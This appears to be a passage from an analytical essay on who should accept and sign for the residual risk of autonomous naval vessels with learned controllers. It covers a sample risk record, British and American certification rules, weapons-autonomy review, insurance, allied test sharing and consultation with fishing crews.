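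- Holding a veto: the flag state can withhold the vessel's certificate. Issuing it allows the owner to send the vessel to sea, without obliging the owner to do so.
- Accepting the residual risk: the owner's operations director decides that the vessel will sail, and answers for the result.

Most of the danger falls on people in other boats, so "accepting" the risk is a slightly misleading term. The director accepts responsibility for imposing it on them, and therefore needs the power to refuse, to pay for more tests and to recall the vessel. A safety manager who cannot delay a sailing is the wrong person to sign, because the manager would take the blame without any control.

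Suppose a surveyor certifies that a vessel's emergency stop works. The owner's staff take the certificate as approval to send the vessel through a strait used by ferries, while the surveyor assumes that the staff have checked how it behaves near ferries. As a result, nobody has accepted the risk of a collision, even though everyone did their job properly.

### A record for the 50-metre vessel

The evidence does not yet support letting the vessel make unescorted transits. Its radar missed two wooden boats that the escort's lookouts saw, and nobody has explained the three errors that the monitor failed to stop. The owner can still approve a narrower use while work on these problems continues.

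| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Use | Transits of the strait with an escort boat in sight and one supervisor for this vessel alone |
| Envelope | Daylight, at most 12 knots, visibility above three miles, waves below 1.5 metres |
| System | Policy version 14 with frozen weights, on the hull and with the radar and monitor used in the trials |
| Evidence | 5,300 hours in the strait, 528 straight rescues, 397 of 400 replayed errors stopped, two wooden boats missing from the radar tracks |
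| Residual risk | A 4 to 11 percent chance of a dangerous pass by an undetected boat while the permission lasts |
| Dissent | The independent test leader would stop all transits until someone explains the three errors. The signatory replies that the escort can stop the vessel |
| Expiry | After 90 days or 1,000 hours, or at once if the policy, hull, sensors or monitor change |
| Withdrawal | The escort has to step in, or another vessel has to turn or slow down |
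| Signatory | The operations director, by name, with the date |

The residual risk comes from the two missed boats. Two misses in 5,300 hours is a rate of one in 2,650 hours, but at 95 percent confidence the true rate could be as high as one in about 840. If the escort prevents nine in ten of these misses from becoming dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous pass in 1,000 hours is between 4 and 11 percent. The nine in ten figure is a guess and should be labeled as one in the record.

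The test leader's dissent should stay in the leader's own words and include the result that would change the leader's mind. The supervisor and the escort's skipper should each be able to suspend the permission immediately, but only the director should be able to restore it.

### The Royal Navy's test boat

Baker and Balfour's *Certifying for Operate Safely* describes the effort to get a safety certificate for Autonomous Pacific 24 (APAC), a standard Royal Navy inflatable boat with an added autonomy package. The paper does not describe any of the boat's software as learned, so the experience it reports concerns autonomy in general.

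The safety argument for a British naval vessel has two halves. The Platform Authority, the technical authority for ships in the Ministry of Defence, has to make the "Safe to Operate" half, which covers the vessel itself. The Royal Navy makes the "Operate Safely" half, which covers how people use the vessel. On a crewed boat, jammed steering falls under the first half and a coxswain speeding through fog falls under the second. On an autonomous boat, the software that chooses the speed is part of the vessel but does the coxswain's job, so speeding through fog could fall under either half.

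This happened with APAC. While people were aboard, the Navy's half covered the danger to other boats. When APAC moved to remote control with nobody aboard (IMO's degree three), the certifiers asked the Platform Authority to cover it. The Platform Authority could supply a reliable emergency stop, which turns off the automation on command or when the link fails, but it could not keep other boats clear, because that depends on where the operators take APAC and how they manage the link.

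Baker and Balfour would leave responsibility for harm to others with the operators. The Platform Authority would have to show that the software behaves predictably when nobody controls it directly, and that the operators can see enough to supervise it or have adequate fail-safes. Baker and Balfour point out that the rules for military drones already treat danger to uninvolved people as an operating matter, which depends on the aircraft's size and speed, the quality of training and how long people are exposed.

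Their division makes sense for software that operators can learn to predict. But operators know a learned policy's risks only from the developer's tests, so each retraining requires re-examining both halves of the argument.

The Naval Authority, which certifies British military vessels, approved APAC at degree three in October 2023 for experiments within limited areas. The regulators, who had no specific criteria of their own, had watched a demonstration for which the experiment team had written success criteria.

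Baker and Balfour ask whether distrust leads certifiers to demand more of autonomous vessels than of crewed ones. Both had worked on the Navy's side of such programmes. They contrast these vessels with a Type 23 frigate, which can carry more than 120 people at over 20 knots in the roughest seas. The contrast is a little unfair because the Navy examines a frigate's crew separately, through Flag Officer Sea Training. APAC has no crew to examine, so some of the extra evidence about its software replaces that examination. But they are right that the criteria are missing, and a developer cannot prepare for a test without a written pass mark.

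Lloyd's Register's *BAE autonomous RIB awarded LR UMS certification* says the classification society's certificate for the boat verifies "stringent safety and operational performance standards". According to Baker and Balfour, such a certificate mainly covers basic functions, such as whether the vessel starts and stops on command. It doesn't cover stopping distance or the range at which the vessel can identify an object, so many naval certifiers would not treat it as significant evidence. Both descriptions can be accurate, but a signatory who counted the certificate as evidence of collision avoidance would be making a serious mistake.

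The Naval Authority has since certified more than 50 boats at degree three, according to Bain (2025), in *The UK Naval Authority Glidepath to Certified IMO Degree 4 Autonomy*. Bain, who leads its ships team, describes three routes to degree four, or full autonomy:

- Cleared water: no other vessel is within three nautical miles, or the vessel keeps to a predicted time and distance of closest approach. If this fails, a person must be able to take control.
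- Proven performance: the vessel detects objects at least as far away as a person at its helm would. The Naval Authority distinguishes open from constrained waters.
- Simulation report: an independent organisation tests in simulation how the vessel applies the COLREGs, and reports to the operator and the Naval Authority.

The simulation report gives the operator the most freedom, which is surprising because IMO's code for autonomous ships does not let simulation replace full-scale tests, and Baker and Balfour argue that only live trials expose the software to the disorder of the real sea. The report can restrict the vessel to certain places or situations. A signatory would be wise to ask for paired runs at sea before using all the freedom the report allows.

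Whichever route a project takes, a government employee called the Accountable Person accepts the remaining risk. This person controls the vessel and has to define how much risk is tolerable. Bain writes that British law expects the people who create a risk to control it. The Naval Authority can refuse a certificate, but it does not take over the risk.

### American risk levels, and the extra review for weapons

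The US military instead decides who signs by the size of the risk. Under the Department of Defense's system-safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, engineers grade each hazard by severity and probability, which together determine whether the risk is high, serious, medium or low. NDIA (2014), a briefing from the National Defense Industrial Association, quotes a 2013 instruction on who then signs. The service's acquisition executive accepts high risks, an official at the level of program executive officer accepts serious ones, and the program manager accepts the rest. A user representative in effect has a veto over high and serious risks, because the clause reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document* requires the representative's formal concurrence.

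Suppose a navy buys the 50-metre vessel, the vessel meets its strait target of one failure in 100,000 hours, and one failure in ten kills somebody. Over 20 years of continuous running, the chance of a fatal collision is about 16 percent. The 2012 edition classes a death as catastrophic, and its example figures class a probability above 10 percent over an item's life as frequent. Together these make the risk high, so the acquisition executive has to sign.

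If an analyst calculates the chance of a catastrophe on a single six-hour transit, the result is about six in a million, which falls in the "remote" band. A remote catastrophe is only a serious risk, so a more junior official could sign for the same vessel. This calculation would be wrong under the standard's definitions, which refer to the life of the item, but the standard also lets a service approve alternative definitions. Anyone who reads such a record should first check what period the probability covers.

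Where software controls something that could kill people, the 2012 edition asks for analysis of the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, along with in-depth safety testing. If that work is incomplete, the program has to record the software's contribution to the risk as high. Such analysis reveals little about a trained network, so a strict reviewer could require the acquisition executive to accept the risk for every learned planner, which may be appropriate for the first few.

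The rules on when a risk acceptance expires suit learned controllers well. Another NDIA briefing explains that an acceptance holds only for a given configuration, set of operating parameters and environment. Someone must sign it before anyone is exposed to the hazard. If experience after fielding shows that the risk is higher or lower than expected, the revised risk needs a new acceptance.

A navy can revise its estimate of a risk after deployment only if someone keeps collecting the data. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The story does not mention vessels, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

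The standard may change soon. The Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) is listed as the current edition. According to an NDIA briefing, a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard by 2024. The briefing outlined a successor, which the responsible bodies would have to approve.

A vessel that carries weapons may also need approval under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

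Under the directive, developers of autonomous weapons must pass a senior review or qualify for an exemption. In the 2023 edition, the Pentagon's heads of policy and acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review an autonomous weapon before it is fielded. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some weapons that defend a deployed unmanned vessel against objects such as incoming drones while an operator supervises. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says the same of the 2012 version.

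Whether a vessel needs this review depends on how it chooses its targets. A vessel can qualify for the exemption if an operator selects every target, even if a learned policy steers it through a fishing fleet. In that case, whoever signs under the safety standard still accepts the risk of the vessel running down a trawler.

The 2023 text may no longer apply. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was in early September, so a programme that relies on an exemption should check that the exemption still exists.

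### The owner's signature, and the insurer's price

On a commercial ship, the owner accepts the risk. The flag state can stop the voyage by refusing a certificate, and the classification society supplies evidence and often does the checking on the flag state's behalf. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency approved the Fugro Vaquita, a remotely operated survey vessel. *Autonomous Shipping Strength in Diversity*, a paper by the law firm HFW, concludes that the vessel can now operate "fully remotely and without restriction in European waters". A British agency can't guarantee that alone, because other countries decide who enters their ports. The approval is evidence about remote control and doesn't support any claim about a learned planner.

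An insurer agrees to pay for certain accidents but takes no responsibility for preventing them. It influences owners through the premium and through its power to refuse cover, which for most owners works as a veto. If the 50-metre vessel has one failure in 100,000 hours, and one failure in ten kills somebody and costs $8 million, its expected claims for fatal collisions are about $70,000 a year. If its monitor shares a radar with the planner and the true rate is one failure in 9,200 hours, they are about $760,000 a year. An insurer that understood the difference would charge more for the shared radar, which would give the owner a reason to buy a second one.

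But the insurer's price can leave out much of the harm. Under an international convention that many countries apply, the owner of a ship of up to 2,000 gross tonnage can usually cap all claims for deaths and injuries in one accident at a little over $4 million. If a collision kills five people and each life is valued at $3 million, the loss is $15 million, but the insurer counts only the amount up to the cap. The person signing off should therefore not rely on the insurer's calculation.

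Insurance will also lead some owners to avoid keeping written dissents on file. Under English law, an insurer on a policy that runs for a fixed period need not pay for a loss if the owner knowingly sent the ship to sea unseaworthy and this caused the loss. A court might well treat a known fault in collision avoidance as unseaworthiness, and a written dissent would prove that the owner knew. Keeping the dissent off file would still be a mistake, because the owner must disclose material facts when buying the policy, and the insurer can cancel it if the owner deliberately hid them. The owner does better to show the insurer the dissent and the reply before the vessel sails.

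### What allies have agreed, and what they have only tried

Another country can influence the threshold by changing the evidence or by withholding something the vessel needs. The mildest influence is a shared test method. iHLS's *Why Navies Are Focusing on How Autonomous Vessels Are Tested* reports that Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency and the Korean Register, a classification society, have agreed to develop such a method for AI perception on unmanned vessels. They plan to test how perception software performs in a wide range of scenarios, and hope other countries will adopt the framework. No results have been reported so far.

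A common method would help because small differences in definition produce large differences in results. One country's laboratory might count a boat as detected when it first appears in a camera frame, and another's only after ten seconds of steady tracking. The same camera could score 99 percent in the first country and 94 percent in the second. A shared definition would remove that difference and still let each country set its own pass mark, whether 95 or 99 percent.

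NATO navies have gone further with ordinary ship safety. Bain chairs the surface ship committees of the International Naval Safety Association, whose Naval Ship Code is a NATO recommendation. The code sets shared safety goals, and each navy chooses how to meet them. The association's Naval Boat Code also lets a certifier treat autonomy as a special function on top of an established boat standard. A partner could then accept another navy's evidence about the hull and stability and spend its own time assessing the autonomy. Each member still sets its own level for acceptance.

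Navies can save more time by recognising each other's test results. If three navies buy the 50-metre vessel and each runs the full 160-day programme, they spend 480 days testing. If 100 days of each programme cover tests that do not depend on local conditions, the navies could run those tests once between them and the remaining 60 days separately, for a total of 280 days.

The Pentagon now requires something similar among American agencies for counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo that requires approvers to use another agency's existing documents if that agency has already cleared the same component, configuration or use. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review unless a material change creates new risk. These details may have changed, because the Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November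 (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). If navies adopted this rule for learned controllers, they would have to count a retrained policy as a material change and unfamiliar traffic as a new use.

Joint exercises show what vessels can do, but people often mistake them for agreements. REPMUS is a yearly exercise in Portugal where navies, companies and researchers try out unmanned systems. The Royal Navy (2024) reports that its experimental unit took APAC there with NATO partners, and later through Portsmouth Harbour among ferries, naval vessels and private boats. In the autonomous tests the boat followed pre-programmed manoeuvres, so the tests are weak evidence that it could choose its own in traffic. Taking part in REPMUS also did not commit any partner to accept APAC's certificate.

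AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, has run joint trials of unmanned maritime systems under the name Maritime Big Play. Such trials can show that one country's operators can work with another's vessels, but a common pass mark for collision avoidance would need a separate agreement.

Exercises could supply better evidence with some planning. *Evaluation and Testing in Operational Environments* (Borges de Sousa, 2024) argues that developers of unmanned maritime systems need to combine modelling, simulation and operational experiments more efficiently. At an exercise such as REPMUS, the 50-metre vessel could complete the 59 encounters needed to check its simulator, using boats whose crews the developer did not choose. Before they arrived, the participants would have to agree on which encounters to run, what counts as failure and who keeps the logs.

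Refusing access is the most direct way for other countries to influence the threshold, and the law of the sea gives them more power to do so in their ports than in the waters outside. A country can set conditions for entering its ports. In its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles, foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, and the country cannot apply its own rules on their design or crewing unless those rules give effect to generally accepted international rules. In a strait used for international navigation, it cannot suspend passage. Lawyers still disagree about whether every unmanned vessel counts as a ship with these rights. IMO's planned binding code could strengthen coastal states by giving them an international standard to enforce.

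Even a refusal limited to ports can change the evidence an owner needs. If the plan for an engine failure on the 50-metre vessel is to shelter in a neighbour's harbour and the neighbour refuses, the owner has to show that the vessel can get home on whatever still works.

### What other seafarers know, and what they are willing to bear

None of these arrangements gives fishing or ferry crews a named role in the sign-off. The American user representative speaks for the people who will operate the system. Pilots and ports have international associations that can comment at IMO, while people who fish from small boats mostly depend on their governments to represent them.

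Some of their comments make factual claims that a measurement could show to be right or wrong. The rest are about how much risk to accept, and people could disagree about these even if they agreed on all the measurements. The owner should handle the two kinds differently.

| Group | Facts it can supply | Judgements about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operators | How often false alarms distract them | Whether one person should be responsible for four vessels |
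| Fishers | Where nets lie, and which boats have no transponder | Whether they should face added danger from a vessel that brings them no benefit |
| Pilots | How ships really take a bend in a cross-tide | How much extra room an unfamiliar vessel should leave |
| Ports | How soon a tug can reach a drifting vessel | Whether a small chance of a blocked channel is worth the trade |
| Coastal states | How many people their rescue services can reach | How much danger to allow for a foreign owner's profit or an ally's defence |

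Facts reported by other seafarers should go to the test team, because they can overturn its results. If fishers report drift nets a mile long, a vessel that keeps half a mile from every boat can still run over the gear. The owner then has to correct the requirement, whatever the signatory thinks of the risk. More testing won't answer a fisher who objects to any added danger, so that objection should go to the signatory or the regulator, who should reply to it in the record. A comment such as "it goes too fast past the harbour" combines a factual report with an objection, so the owner should ask what happened and at what speed before deciding where to send it.

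The owner could show 30 local skippers replays of simulated encounters and ask each to mark when they would turn away. If 12 of them would turn before the vessel acts, the vessel is forcing other crews to act, which is a failure under its own assurance case. The owner should do this before fixing the operating envelope, and on the quay rather than at a public meeting, which would mostly attract people with strong views and time to attend. It should also pay the skippers for their time.

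Once the vessel is at sea, other crews need a number to call and a confidential way to report close passes. These reports could matter beyond one strait. According to the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), IMO will use data from its voluntary code to identify needed amendments. Including reports from other vessels would give their crews some influence on the binding version of the code.

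Consultation can also shift the burden onto the people consulted. An owner who learns that wooden boats do not show up on radar might ask every fisher to fit a reflector. That may be the cheapest way to reduce the risk, but the owner should pay for the reflectors and still assume that some boats will not have one.

### When many people have a say

Adding signatories can make the checking of an assurance case less thorough. Suppose one careful reviewer finds 80 percent of the serious errors. Three reviewers who each rely on the others, and so find only 40 percent each, will together find 78 percent if they miss errors independently, and fewer if they all read the same summary. After an accident, each can also blame the other two. The remedy is to have one person accept the risk, with every other contribution, including dissent, recorded by role. A single signatory is easier to pressure, which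 is a good reason to give the flag state or an independent certifier a veto that the signatory cannot remove.

Requiring every ally's approval can block a sound vessel. If five countries must all approve it, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the vessel is approved only 59 percent of the time. Allies can avoid most of this problem if they all accept a common minimum set of tests, each country adds only what its own waters require, and a refusal applies only to the waters and ports of the country that made it. This works less well when the vessel needs to refuel in a refusing country's port.

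A country that refuses should name the hazard and the test result that would change its decision. The counter-drone memo similarly requires anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation. It also, sensibly, requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. But if only refusals need an explanation, a busy official will find it easier to approve, so approvals should require just as much explanation.

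The most eager partner can cause the opposite problem by announcing that its vessel will join an exercise in June, which leaves the others to justify keeping it out. Each country should therefore keep its own sign-off, with its own expiry date, and count an ally's tests, but not its approval, as evidence. An early adopter's experience is valuable to the others if that country shares its failures as well as its successes.

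The same pressure can arise within one country. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that in September 2026 the US defence secretary ordered preparations for a separate command for autonomous warfare. A Senate committee's bill, which Congress had not yet adopted, would create a similar command with its own authority over operational testing. Bringing testers closer to operators could make the tests more realistic, but a command that wants the vessels should not be the only body deciding whether they passed.

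Secrecy is the hardest obstacle to shared evidence. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports a spokesperson's statement that the Pentagon does not comment on the Directive 3000.09 review of any particular weapon. Navies also have good reason to hide which encounters defeat a controller. Allies can work around some of this by having a trusted laboratory test one navy's software against a partner's secret encounters and report only the number and severity of failures. The partner learns whether the vessel meets its standard, and neither navy has to show the other its test set or code.

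Fishing crews need less information than allies do. They need to know where the vessel operates, what lights it shows, what it will do when they approach and whom to call if it does something else. None of this would help an enemy much, since an observer with binoculars could learn most of it in a week.
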